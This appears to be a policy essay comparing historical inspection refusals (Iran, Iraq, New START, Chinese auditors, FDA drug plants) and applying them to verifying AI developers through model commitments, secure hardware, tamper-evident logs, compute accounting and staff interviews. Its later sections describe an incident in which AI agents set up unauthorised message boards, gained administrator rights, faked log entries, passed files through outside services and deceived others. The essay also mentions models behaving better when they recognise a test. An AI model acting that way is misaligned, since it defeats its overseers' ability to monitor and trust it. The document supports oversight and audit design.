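According to the IAEA's latest report, reproduced in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), the agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations on 12 June 2025. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The inspectors left at the end of June because the IAEA withdrew them for their safety, not because Iran expelled them. But on 2 July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. The IAEA's director general insisted that no country can suspend its safeguards agreement.

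Britain, France and Germany responded on 28 August with a procedure known as snapback. It would restore the UN's old sanctions after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so Russia and China couldn't block it with a veto. On 9 September, Iran signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would resume. The three countries thought this was too little, and the sanctions returned on 28 September. By November, inspectors had visited some undamaged sites but none of the bombed ones, according to Radio Farda's *آژانس*. On 20 November, the board asked for regular reports on Iran's uranium, and Iran said the same day that the Cairo agreement was over.

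A second war began on 28 February 2026. In September, the board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant that month but no other facility, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. On 13 November, the IAEA reported that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material from peaceful uses. Its figure for Iran's most highly enriched uranium, 440.9 kilograms, dates from June 2025. That amount would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) adds that the agency still doesn't know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared the day before the bombing began.

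Sanctions and war have so far left the IAEA with less access in Iran than it had before them. The lost access is not evidence that Iran is building a bomb. Iran has a stronger reason for secrecy than most hosts of inspections, since an attacker who learned where its surviving uranium was could bomb it.

### Iraq and the UN inspectors

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles. It created a commission, UNSCOM, to check compliance alongside the IAEA. A resolution that August gave the inspectors some of the strongest formal rights any inspectors have had, with "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access" to any site, record or vehicle they chose.

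Iraq obstructed UN weapons inspectors from the start. In June 1991, its soldiers fired into the air to keep inspectors from lorries carrying uranium-enrichment equipment. In September, it held a team in a Baghdad car park for four days because the inspectors wouldn't give back documents about its nuclear programme. In July 1992, inspectors waited outside the Ministry of Agriculture for 17 days, and when a team finally searched the building, it found nothing important. Even so, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) located and destroyed large quantities of weapons.

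Iraq said it was protecting its sovereignty and national security, and accused UNSCOM of spying for the United States. In November 1997, it expelled the American inspectors. The spying accusation turned out to be partly justified. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's eavesdropping on Iraqi communications for its own purposes. Governments lent UNSCOM most of its staff and paid them, which made it hard to say whom an inspector worked for. The UN employed the staff of UNSCOM's successor directly.

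The main penalty, a trade embargo, had been in place since August 1990, before inspections began. Blocking a site could prolong the embargo but would otherwise do Iraq little further harm. Iraq also had reason to doubt that cooperating would end it. In March 1997, the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that the Council should lift sanctions once Iraq had met its weapons obligations, and the United States could veto any attempt to lift them.

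On 31 October 1998, Iraq ended all cooperation with UNSCOM. It gave way two weeks later, with American bombers already in the air, but on 15 December UNSCOM's head, Richard Butler, reported that Iraq still wasn't cooperating fully. He withdrew his staff the next day, hours before the United States and Britain began four days of bombing, and Iraq then refused to have them back. People often describe this, wrongly, as Iraq throwing the inspectors out. Inspections resumed nearly four years later, on 27 November 2002, when the United States was threatening to invade.

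After the invasion, American-led investigators concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. Iraq had therefore obstructed inspectors for years while having far less to hide than most governments supposed. This is the best-known example of the problem in the disclosure model discussed earlier, in which outsiders can't tell a host with something to hide from one that refuses for other reasons. Several governments mistakenly treated Iraq's refusals as near proof of guilt.

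### Russia and New START

The United States and Russia suspended inspections under New START, their treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States wanted to resume them, Russia announced on 8 August 2022 that it was temporarily closing its sites to inspection. It argued that Western sanctions, visa rules and closed airspace stopped its own inspectors from reaching the United States. The State Department disputed this.

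The United States formally declared Russia in breach of New START on 31 January 2023. Three weeks later, President Putin suspended Russia's participation. *The New START Treaty* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, attributes the suspension to US violations, mainly that the United States had stopped counting 56 submarine missile launchers and 41 bombers after converting them. In his own speech, Putin spoke more about the war in Ukraine.

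The treaty included no penalty for refusal, so the United States could only respond in kind. In March 2023, it stopped sharing its regular data on its forces, and in June it revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. Russia lost information and visits that it had already shown it could do without.

The United States and Russia last inspected each other's nuclear forces in early 2020, although Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) dates the end of inspections to 2023. For almost six years, each country relied on satellites and the other's word. Both said they were keeping to the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads, but by 2024 the State Department could no longer confirm that Russia was doing so.

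The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia offered to keep to its limits for another year, but the United States wanted a new agreement that included China, which refused to take part. That week, negotiators agreed that new talks should start soon (Africanews, *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires*, 2026). Six months later, there was still no dialogue (Kommersant, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). On 28 September, the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). By late October the treaty had no replacement, though President Trump had said he was willing to discuss disarmament with Putin and Xi Jinping at a summit in November (An ninh Thủ đô, *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí*, 2026).

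### The auditors of Chinese companies

After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the firms, including foreign ones, that audit companies listed in the United States. The Chinese government refused to let it inspect firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, arguing that audit papers could contain state secrets and that a foreign regulator had no right to conduct inspections in China.

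The refusal lasted for more than a decade, according to Orrick's *PCAOB Secures Complete Inspection Access to Audits of Chinese Companies* (2022). During that time, more than 200 Chinese companies sold shares to American investors. The PCAOB could in principle have struck off the audit firms, but that would have forced many large companies off the exchanges at once, and it never did.

In 2020, the Chinese chain Luckin Coffee admitted that it had invented hundreds of millions of dollars in sales. President Trump signed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act that December. Under the Act, if the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) found for three years running that China was blocking its inspections, the Securities and Exchange Commission had to ban trading in the affected companies' shares. The PCAOB made its first such finding in December 2021.

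The two sides signed an agreement on 26 August 2022. PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) lists three conditions that the board had set:

1. It alone would choose which firms, audits and possible violations to examine, without consulting the Chinese authorities.
2. Its inspectors would see complete audit papers, with nothing removed, and could keep what they needed.
3. It could interview and take testimony from everyone involved in the audits.

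The PCAOB then tested the agreement by sending more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks to inspect eight audits at two firms. It deliberately chose types of audit that China had previously withheld, including those of large state-owned companies. On 15 December, it voted that it had full access. The following May, it published reports of serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits.

Deloitte's *PCAOB Secures Complete Access to Inspect and Investigate Chinese Firms* (2022) quotes the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, as saying that access to Chinese audit firms "was only possible because of the leverage Congress created". Her agency had an interest in praising the law that strengthened it, but the timing supports her claim. Years of negotiation had failed, and the PCAOB gained access two years after Congress set a deadline, without the SEC having to ban any company.

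The deadline was cut from three years to two only on 29 December 2022, two weeks after the PCAOB's vote, though accounts of the episode often also credit the shorter deadline for China's decision to grant access. Chinese officials did know the cut might happen, because the Senate had passed a bill in June 2021 that would have brought a ban forward from 2024 to 2023. The main effect of the change is to make a second refusal riskier for China. The SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, had already warned that the PCAOB would need full access in 2023 and beyond, as Greenberg Traurig's *PCAOB Announces Complete Access to Inspect and Investigate Chinese Public Accounting Firms* (2022) notes.

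The success was partial. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They may have had other reasons, but leaving was the only certain way to stop the PCAOB from inspecting their auditors' future work papers.

### Drug plants that sell to the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may enter and inspect drug plants at reasonable times and in a reasonable manner. Since July 2012, US law has treated a drug as adulterated if the owner of the plant "delays, denies, or limits an inspection, or refuses to permit entry". Selling an adulterated drug is illegal, and the FDA doesn't have to prove that anything is wrong with the drug itself. In 2017, Congress extended the rule to medical devices.

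The FDA explains how it interprets these words in *Circumstances that Constitute Delaying, Denying, Limiting, or Refusing a Drug or Device* (2024). Its examples include leaving an inspector in a conference room for hours without the relevant documents or staff, sending the workforce home and claiming that production has stopped, and supplying a spreadsheet that the inspector can't search or sort. Handing over only some of the requested records also counts, as does redacting them unreasonably, which the FDA defines as hiding information it is entitled to inspect. A plant can still give a reasonable explanation, such as needing time to fetch many records from storage or requiring inspectors to put on sterile clothing before they enter a clean room.

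The law also exempts some records from inspection, including financial data, prices and most personnel files. Research data is exempt too, with large exceptions for drugs and devices.

The FDA doesn't accept trade secrecy as a reason to withhold information from its inspectors. In June 2016, an FDA inspector asked Baoying County Fukang, a Chinese manufacturer, how it tested its products for microbes, and its representative said this was a trade secret. The inspector replied that the FDA needed the details and wouldn't disclose them, but the company still refused (Brennan 2016, *FDA Warns Chinese Drugmaker for Refusing Inspection, Unsanitary Conditions*). On 20 September, the FDA put the company on two import alerts (BioPharm International, *FDA Puts China Firm Import Alert*). Under an import alert, officials can stop a company's goods at the border without examining them.

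That took 106 days from the start of the inspection. Redica's *Delay, Denial, or Limiting of Inspections Since 2008* lists two other firms that the FDA put on its alert for refusing inspection. Beijing Shunxin Meihua, which made raw material for the blood thinner heparin, barred inspectors from its production area in February 2014 and was added to the alert 153 days later. Beijing Taiyang kept inspectors out of a warehouse in November 2015. It let them in the next day, but by then many of the drums they had seen through the window were gone. The FDA added the firm to the alert after 164 days.

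The penalty is less automatic than the law suggests. Redica counted 12 warning letters between 2008 and 2016 in which the FDA complained of obstruction, but only these three firms went on the refusal list. All three were also on a separate list for poor manufacturing, so it's hard to tell how much the refusal alone affected them. The effect of refusal is also hard to isolate for Tianjin Darentang, which in March 2024 banned photographs of dirty machines and handed over batch records with the weights blacked out. *Limiting Plant Access and Sharing Redacted Documents Results in Import Alert* (Chapman, 2025) reports that the FDA blocked the firm's drugs that August, but for manufacturing faults.

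Punishment for deceiving inspectors can also take years. At an Indian plant of Fresenius Kabi Oncology in 2013, staff removed computers before inspectors arrived, and one employee tried to hide records in his pocket. The FDA didn't put the plant on an import alert. The company pleaded guilty in the United States in 2021 and agreed to pay $50 million.

A plant has a clear way off the refusal list. In its notice for the current alert, the FDA (2026) tells officials to keep detaining the company's drugs, generally until the agency has completed an inspection. A private inspector's report can only help the FDA decide whom to visit first. Redica's list doesn't follow the three firms any further, so it doesn't show how many later admitted inspectors. Some drugs also get through despite the penalty. The trade publication Pink Sheet reports that a Texas company distributed ingredients from a supplier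 that was under an import alert and had refused an inspection.

### Automatic penalties and dependence on a market

| Case | Host's stated reason | Penalty, and who decided on it | Time from refusal to penalty | Access afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 2002 | Needed its reactor after losing fuel oil | UN sanctions; Security Council | Over 3 years 9 months, after a nuclear test | Returned 2007 to 2009; none since |
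| Iran, 2025 | Attacks on its nuclear sites | UN sanctions; three European governments, with no veto possible | 88 days | A few sites, then only Bushehr |
| Iraq, 1998 | Sovereignty; spying by inspectors | Existing embargo, then bombing; US and Britain | 46 days to the bombing | None for nearly four years |
| Russia, 2022 | Its own inspectors couldn't travel | Loss of US data and visits; US government | Over seven months | Never returned |
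| Chinese audit firms, to 2022 | State secrets; sovereignty | Threatened trading ban; US regulators under a fixed rule | Ban due after three yearly findings; never needed | Full access in 2022 |
| Drug plants, 2014 to 2016 | Trade secrets, or none | Drugs stopped at the border; FDA | 106 to 164 days | Needed to get off the list |

Regulators had the most success where a law fixed the penalty in advance and the host needed the market that the penalty would close. In the PCAOB and FDA cases, a specialist agency applied a rule and didn't need the support of a majority of governments, some of them friendly to the host. The penalties still weren't fully automatic, because the PCAOB had to vote and the FDA has to choose which plants to list.

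The Chinese and drug cases combine both conditions, so they can't show which one matters more. Chinese companies wanted American capital just as much in 2015 as in 2022, but inspectors weren't let in until there was a credible penalty for refusing, so dependence alone wasn't enough. Iran in 2025 faced a penalty that was almost automatic once any one of three governments triggered it, but after years of heavy sanctions it had less trade left to lose. It offered some access while the threat was pending and withdrew the offer after the sanctions returned. The bombing makes Iran a poor test, but the case suggests that an automatic penalty is weak against a host that doesn't need the market.

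Iraq needed to sell its oil and the embargo hurt it badly, but it had no reason to believe that opening its sites would end the embargo. The FDA's alert and the 2020 law both specified exactly how the host could escape the penalty. Such a provision may be as important as speed, and a legislature can easily include one.

Political penalties also gave inspected countries new excuses to reduce access. North Korea, Iran and Russia each cited the other side's pressure when they did so, and then offered to restore some access in return for concessions. A drug company can hardly do the same, because it has nothing to trade that the FDA needs.

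These are only a handful of cases, though, and the hosts differ in ways that a table can't correct for. A government that thinks a nuclear weapon will keep it in power may accept almost any economic loss to get one, so in the inspection model its gain from cheating is enormous. A drug company that skips some tests gains the money those tests would have cost.

### How far the comparison carries to AI developers

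AI developers are more like drug companies than like North Korea, because they sell to customers in the United States and Europe, need outside capital to train their next models, and have no army. A law that closed a valuable market to any developer that refused an inspection should therefore have a good chance of working. A condition on stock-market listing, as in the Chinese case, might also affect Anthropic, given its planned share sale, but it would not affect a developer that stayed private.

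The current AI laws instead leave the penalty for refusing access to the discretion of the European Commission or the Illinois Attorney General, and either could take years to act. Voluntary audits are weaker still, since METR has no right of access to OpenAI that a penalty could enforce.

A rule like the FDA's would stop an AI model from reaching customers, but the Hugging Face attack came out of an internal test, and a sales ban wouldn't directly stop such tests. A law could also treat refusal as a reason to halt training or internal use, although that would be harder to enforce than a border check. A regulator may also be afraid to use the penalty. The FDA has sometimes exempted drugs from import alerts to avoid shortages. If hospitals and government departments relied on one developer's model, its regulator would face the same problem on a larger scale, and the developer would know it.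 A penalty that grew in stages, beginning with a ban on new releases, would be more credible than one that shut down all of the developer's models at once.

A common objection to all these comparisons is that inspectors in other fields know what they are measuring. The IAEA weighs uranium, New START inspectors counted warheads, and the FDA checks a batch against a written specification. There is no agreed way to measure how far a model can be trusted, so an AI auditor could get full access and still be unable to say whether the developer had passed.

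This objection is serious for any law that would punish a developer for failing an audit, but much weaker for one that would punish refusing it. An FDA inspector can establish that a company locked a door or blacked out a column without knowing anything about the quality of the drug. The PCAOB's three conditions concern who picks the files, whether the files are complete and whom the inspectors may question. None requires a measure of audit quality, even though the PCAOB's work largely consists of judging other people's judgement. A regulator could apply the same conditions to an AI developer now. Under them, OpenAI's approved list of staff for Apollo to question would count as a limit on the inspection.

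The lack of agreed measures still makes it hard to settle the scope of access. The FDA can call a redaction unreasonable because the law and decades of manufacturing rules establish what it is entitled to see. A developer that withheld its training logs could argue in good faith that they had no bearing on safety, and a court would have few standards for judging that claim. Legislators could reduce the problem by listing the records a developer must open, such as incident files, monitoring alerts and logs of internal use. Arguments about what the records mean could then wait until the auditor has read them.

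## How an auditor checks that access is genuine and complete

A developer could open every record on such a list and still mislead the auditor, deliberately or by accident. The tested model may not be the one on sale, the logs may have gaps, staff may have rehearsed their answers, and the list of projects may be incomplete. Models can also behave better when they recognise a test. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic says outside evaluators need the skill to notice when this has spoiled an evaluation.

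Most of the available checks compare something the developer supplies with something it can't easily change. They are weakest where the developer controls both.

### Whether it is the right model

In June 2026, Anthropic said it would sometimes make its Claude Fable model perform worse without telling the user. According to the model's system card (the report a developer publishes with a model), this would happen if a classifier detected someone using Fable to develop frontier language models, which its terms of service forbade. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* describes the case and argues that developers should take guarantees about what they serve as seriously as their published specifications for model behavior. An auditor who used an ordinary account to measure how well Fable could help with AI research might have measured the degraded version.

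A developer may also serve a smaller model, or compress the weights to save money. An auditor with a reference copy of the model can detect compression quite easily. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists one method, Activation-DiFR, which reduces a model's activations to short fingerprints that the auditor can compare with those from the reference copy. In its creators' tests, just two output tokens (word fragments) were enough for almost perfect detection of weights compressed to 4 bits each.

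Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that methods of this kind work when the verifier has the weights, the full prompt and the random seed. METR's staff could in principle run such a comparison on Anthropic's computers if Anthropic let them, but a hospital that buys access to Claude couldn't.

### A commitment to the weights, step by step

With a cryptographic commitment, a developer can fix its weights on a certain date without revealing them. On 2 November, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that combines a commitment with proofs about a model's answers. Anthropic built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. An auditor could use a system of this kind as follows:

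1. The developer cuts the weights into blocks and runs each block through a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint. It then hashes the fingerprints together in pairs, and repeats this until only one is left. Cryptographers call this structure a Merkle tree and the last fingerprint its root.
2. The developer gives the auditor the root before testing begins. Changing a single weight would change the root, and nobody knows a practical way to find other weights that produce the same one.
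3. During the audit, the auditor asks for proofs of some of the model's answers. Each proof establishes that the committed weights turn this prompt into this answer. The auditor needs only the commitment, the prompt, the answer and the proof to check it.
4. After release, the auditor sends prompts as an ordinary customer and asks for proofs against the same commitment. If the developer can't provide them, it may be serving something else.

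FlashProve uses a more complicated commitment that also keeps the proofs from revealing the weights. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives performance figures for Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters whose weights anyone can download. Making the commitment takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests, after which the developer must make a new one. One H100, a chip widely used for AI, can then prove about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes, and a single thread on an ordinary processor can check it in about 21 seconds.

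Proving took about 72 times as long per chip as standard software took to process the same text, and about 94 times as long at the heaviest load. That is far too much computing to do for every customer's request, but an auditor needs proofs for only a sample. At 110 tokens a second, proofs for 10,000 requests of 1,024 tokens would take about 26 hours on one H100. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

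The auditor should receive all the answers before choosing which ones need proofs. A developer that knew the choice beforehand could use the right model for those answers and a cheaper one for the rest.

### What a proof leaves open

FlashProve works on a version of the model that calculates only with whole numbers. Companies normally serve models that use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds at each step, and the small differences add up. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that when researchers checked 192 stored replies generated by ordinary floating-point software, none matched the whole-number version's top choice at every token.

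*Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which describes a rival system, reports that FlashProve's preferred token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Even at the lower rate, a 100-token reply would match in full less than one time in a thousand if the differences were independent. An honest developer that serves the ordinary 16-bit model would therefore fail an exact check almost every time. FlashProve also offers a check that tolerates some differences, but passing it doesn't establish how the developer generated the text.

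A developer could avoid the mismatch by serving customers the whole-number version, though customers would have to accept any loss of quality. Even then, FlashProve wouldn't check the random sampling that chatbots use to vary their replies, and it would accept a shortened reply as complete. It works with only one family of model designs, called mixture-of-experts, and handles at most 1,024 tokens, whereas many of the agents' transcripts from the Hugging Face attack ran to millions.

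The other systems make different compromises:

| System | What a proof covers | Reported cost | Proof size | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Chosen tokens from a whole-number version of the model | About 110 tokens a second on one H100, for a 400-billion-parameter model | About 19 MB | Differs from the ordinary version; no sampling |
| Sable | A whole reply, including sampling and where it stops | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens, for a 32-billion-parameter model | 135 MiB | Unsuitable for repeated use on secret weights |
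| FlashProve-Next | Random parts of the ordinary floating-point computation | 450 seconds of GPU time for one proof, for a 0.6-billion-parameter model | 8 MiB | Tolerates a good deal of cheating by default |

Each Sable proof reveals a little about the model's weights, and Solberg calculates that closed weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. Sable therefore suits audits of models whose weights are already public. FlashProve-Next comes from a single independent researcher. Under its default settings, a provider could skip just under half the computation for every response and still pass. Song acknowledges this but argues that the usual ways to save money, such as using a smaller model, would affect much more than half. Lowering the tolerance from 50% to 10% would raise the number of samples from 315 to 2,073, so proofs would take about 6.6 times as much work.

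None of these systems can establish the identity of the model behind a commitment. Ticong notes that customers need to get the commitment from a trusted party that vouches for the model's identity, because a company could commit to a weak model and truthfully prove that it serves that model. The auditor is well placed to be that party. Its report could include the commitment for the model it tested, and hospitals or regulators could then check later answers against it.

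Participants in the *AViD Workshop 2026* thought current methods could already prove which version of a model was running. FlashProve supports this view for short texts from a specially prepared model, but is less convincing for commercial services. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that its paper, formal proofs and working code all match. Anthropic hasn't announced plans to use FlashProve for Claude.

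### Secure hardware

Secure hardware gives an auditor similar evidence without the overhead of a mathematical proof. When an enclave starts, the chip records a fingerprint of the enclave's software and signs it with a key built in by the chip's maker. This signed record is called a hardware attestation. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells such systems, describes a "clean room" in which the auditor supplies the test and the code to run it, and the developer supplies the weights. The weights stay inside, and the auditor receives only the results of a computation both sides agreed on.

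Google DeepMind (2026) announced a pilot of this arrangement in August. The evaluator couldn't see the weights of Google's Gemini model, and Google couldn't see the evaluator's prompts. Hiding the prompts helps an auditor because a developer that had seen them could train the model to answer them.

The attestation covers only what ran in the enclave. To learn whether customers get the same model, the auditor would need attestations from the servers customers use. Everyone must also trust the chip maker's keys and software. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company published TEE.fail, an attack that lets someone with physical access to a server extract such keys using equipment that costs less than $1,000. The developer or its cloud provider normally has that access. An auditor who suspects deliberate fraud would therefore want the test to run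 on a machine in a building that neither of them controls.

### Whether the records are complete

Auditors sometimes can't test the model itself. METR couldn't query the main model involved in the Hugging Face attack because, according to OpenAI, the company had deactivated and encrypted it, and even OpenAI's own researchers couldn't use it. The investigators had to rely on records, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how they tested those records.

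The auditors began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search tends to find agents that did something obviously suspicious and can miss those that helped less visibly. For the auditors' last visit, OpenAI supplied a fuller set of 1,196 transcripts, found through a simple search for the agents' message board. Some of these were also in the first set.

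METR then picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this, it concluded that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Because many transcripts were missing small parts, it estimated that they contained a bit over 90% of that activity.

Auditors can use this method widely because it checks one set of records against another. It can't find activity that appears in neither set. Some agents exchanged files on outside services, and an agent that never used the board would have been missing from both the messages and the larger set of transcripts. OpenAI also supplied both datasets. METR couldn't search the company's systems directly, although it could ask for more data and got it several times. An auditor who suspected the developer of hiding something would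 want one dataset from another source, such as Hugging Face's server logs.

The earlier sampling figures also hold only if the auditor draws from the full set of records. The safest procedure is for the developer to hand over a numbered index of all its records before it learns what the auditor is looking for. The auditor then picks numbers at random, and the developer must explain any missing record.

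#### Tamper-evident logs

An index doesn't stop anyone from editing the records, but a tamper-evident log can reveal edits. Each new entry includes a fingerprint of the one before it, so an entry that is later changed no longer matches its fingerprint. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate the fingerprints to hide the change, but they wouldn't match the outside copies if the developer had sent the latest fingerprint to an outsider each day.

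This would have helped in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the computers that ran it. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had altered the messages in any important way but couldn't rule it out. If an outsider had held OpenAI's daily fingerprints, METR could have checked whether anyone had changed an entry after the day it was written.

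A tamper-evident log can still contain entries that were false when they were written. The agents found a way to make it look as if they had run a different command, and METR found such faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts. All those it found were small experiments and easy to spot. A separate record, such as a network traffic log, kept on a machine the agents couldn't reach would guard against this better than stronger protection for the transcripts.

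#### Bills and training records

Billing records can reveal work that the developer never logged or declared. Suppose a cloud company's bills show that a developer used 40 million chip-hours in three months. The developer's records account for 22 million hours of training, 12 million of serving customers and 4 million of small experiments. The auditor can then ask what the remaining 2 million were used for.

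On H100s at a typical training speed, 2 million chip-hours would perform about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. This is 3% of the 10²⁶ at which the Illinois law begins to apply, so the gap is too small to hide a new frontier model trained from scratch. But it is more than enough compute to retrain an existing model for a new purpose. The developer could also have labelled a secret project as "experiments". A company that owns its data centres receives no such bill.

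An auditor can test those labels by repeating some of the work. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* gives an example of a rule requiring developers to commit every checkpoint, and the data used between checkpoints, to an independent body without revealing them. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI.) An auditor could then pick two neighbouring checkpoints, rerun the training between them, and check whether the result matches the later one. Repeating 1% of a run costs about 1% as much as the original.

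Small rounding differences between chips can make a rerun diverge slightly even when the developer has been honest, so the auditor has to decide how much difference to accept. Reruns also can't reveal a checkpoint that the developer never committed. To detect one, the auditor has to go back to the total amount of computing used.

### What staff say in private

Staff can tell an auditor about things that aren't on any list. The agreed period for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack began on 26 June, but several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May. OpenAI said something similar in a public talk. Both accounts suggested that the July attack was part of a longer pattern, which METR's investigation didn't cover.

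METR spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and found them forthcoming. The researchers mainly helped METR understand the incident and the data. An auditor checking a developer's account of itself would do better to choose people from the full staff list, including junior engineers and people who recently left, and to interview them without a manager or company lawyer present. Asking several people separately how they handled the same incident makes a rehearsed story easier to spot, because they are less likely to have prepared the small details. The auditor can then compare those details with the logs.

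Even honest staff may hold back in private interviews, because a manager of a small team may easily guess who said what. Lists of approved interviewees, such as OpenAI's for Apollo, make guessing easier because the company knows whom the auditor met. Anthropic allows staff to speak freely to METR on most subjects, but an employee still has to decide whether a damaging remark is worth the risk.

Random interviews are also a poor way to find a secret that few people know. Suppose five of a developer's 500 researchers know about an undeclared project. An auditor who picks 30 researchers at random has a 27% chance of interviewing at least one of the five. A protected reporting channel is open to all 500. If each of the five independently had a 20% chance of using it, there would be a 67% chance that at least one did.

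That 20% depends on how safe the channel is. The channel should run on the auditor's systems, not the developer's, and the law or the audit contract should forbid retaliation. Some reports will be mistaken or malicious, so the auditor should treat each as a lead and look for records that confirm it.

### Undeclared computing

A developer could hide a project from an auditor by running it off its premises, with separate staff and billing. The auditor would then have to look for the computers. The best guide to this is research on how countries could check each other's compliance with an AI treaty, where one side may be hiding an entire site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that many of the mechanisms for verifying a treaty would also work for domestic rules.

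A run of 10²⁶ operations would keep 100,000 H100s busy for about a month. With their servers and cooling, they would draw about 140 megawatts, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes. A new site of that size needs a large building, a grid connection and many chips, so satellite images, planning records and sales records could reveal it. The same run would be much harder to notice at a site that already drew 1,000 megawatts, because training a secret model looks very similar to serving customers from outside the site.

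*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of verification, which cover features built into chips, devices outside the chips, and methods that rely on people. Its implementation chapters discuss network taps, analog sensors (which measure physical quantities such as power) and whistleblower programmes. The table combines these methods with outside observation.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Whose consent it needs |
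|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | New sites and their approximate size | What the computers do; chips in ordinary data centres | Nobody's |
| Chip sales and shipping records | How many chips a developer or country has bought | Smuggled, resold or rented chips | The chip makers', unless a law compels them |
| Power readings | How hard a site is working, and when | The difference between training and other heavy use | The power company's or, inside the site, the host's |
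| Network taps | Traffic between chips that suggests a large training run | Small runs; cables without a tap | The host's |
| Features built into chips | A signed record of what each chip ran | Older chips; flaws in the feature | The host's, and the chip maker's help |
| Rerunning part of the work | Whether declared work was what the host claimed | Work that nobody declared | The host's |
| Whistleblowers | The purpose of a site, and who works there | Secrets that nobody is willing to report | Nobody's, though the host may punish them |

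Methods that need nobody's consent can find a large site and suggest how many chips it holds. They can't show which model is running, so they mainly help inspectors decide where to ask for entry. Network taps could then reduce the number of visits, because they can monitor continuously and report only totals. But inspectors would have to enter at least once to confirm that the taps covered every cable, and return at unpredictable times to check that nobody had laid a new one.

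A host state that wanted to cheat could refuse to admit inspectors, as in the nuclear cases. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes "substantial political will" for cooperation, which is reasonable for planning a treaty but leaves out much of the problem of refusal. A company inside one country is in a weaker position than a state, because that country's government can order the power company, the cloud provider and the chip maker to hand over their records without asking the developer.

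Satellites, power meters and sales records already exist, but many of the devices that would sit on or beside the chips have not been built or have not faced a serious attempt to defeat them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* devotes a chapter to open problems. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) called for red-teaming exercises in which people try to evade the methods. It would be worth running these exercises on a company's own data centre before two rival governments have to rely on the methods. No AI treaty uses any of them yet, so there is no record of how often they fail or raise false alarms.

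### Six people and a great many transcripts

All these checks take skilled people's time. METR has six staff at Anthropic, which has thousands of employees. Even six excellent auditors could not routinely check model commitments, sample logs, interview staff and reconcile computing bills while running their own tests. The highest AI Assurance Levels assume several years' work or several independent teams.

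Reading transcripts is an auditor's worst bottleneck. METR had about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face attack. If each had contained only a million tokens, one person reading 250 words a minute would have needed more than 30 years of full-time work to read them all, and six people would have needed more than five. At the highest speed OpenAI allowed METR, AI agents could have processed the same amount in under four minutes.

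That speed depended on OpenAI. METR used about $400,000 of free credits over six days, and OpenAI raised METR's limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. A less helpful developer could have given METR the same transcripts with a much lower limit, leaving most of them unread. An access agreement should therefore specify how much computing power the auditor gets as well as which files it may see.

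The AI agents were also unreliable, as METR and Redwood had warned. They wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which often failed to highlight the most important findings. METR found that they tended to uncritically accept the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about, so they might describe its deceptions too charitably. Their reports were hard to check because the underlying messages made little sense without a lot of context. Some errors went unnoticed for a while, and METR expected others remained.

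METR was also cautious because it did the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and other copies of that model had taken part in the misconduct under investigation. METR saw no specific case of the model lying in the analysis but wasn't confident that it would have noticed one. Using another company's model would reduce this risk, but would usually mean sending OpenAI's secrets to a rival. Auditors could avoid that by running an open-weight model on the developer's computers, although it might be less capable.

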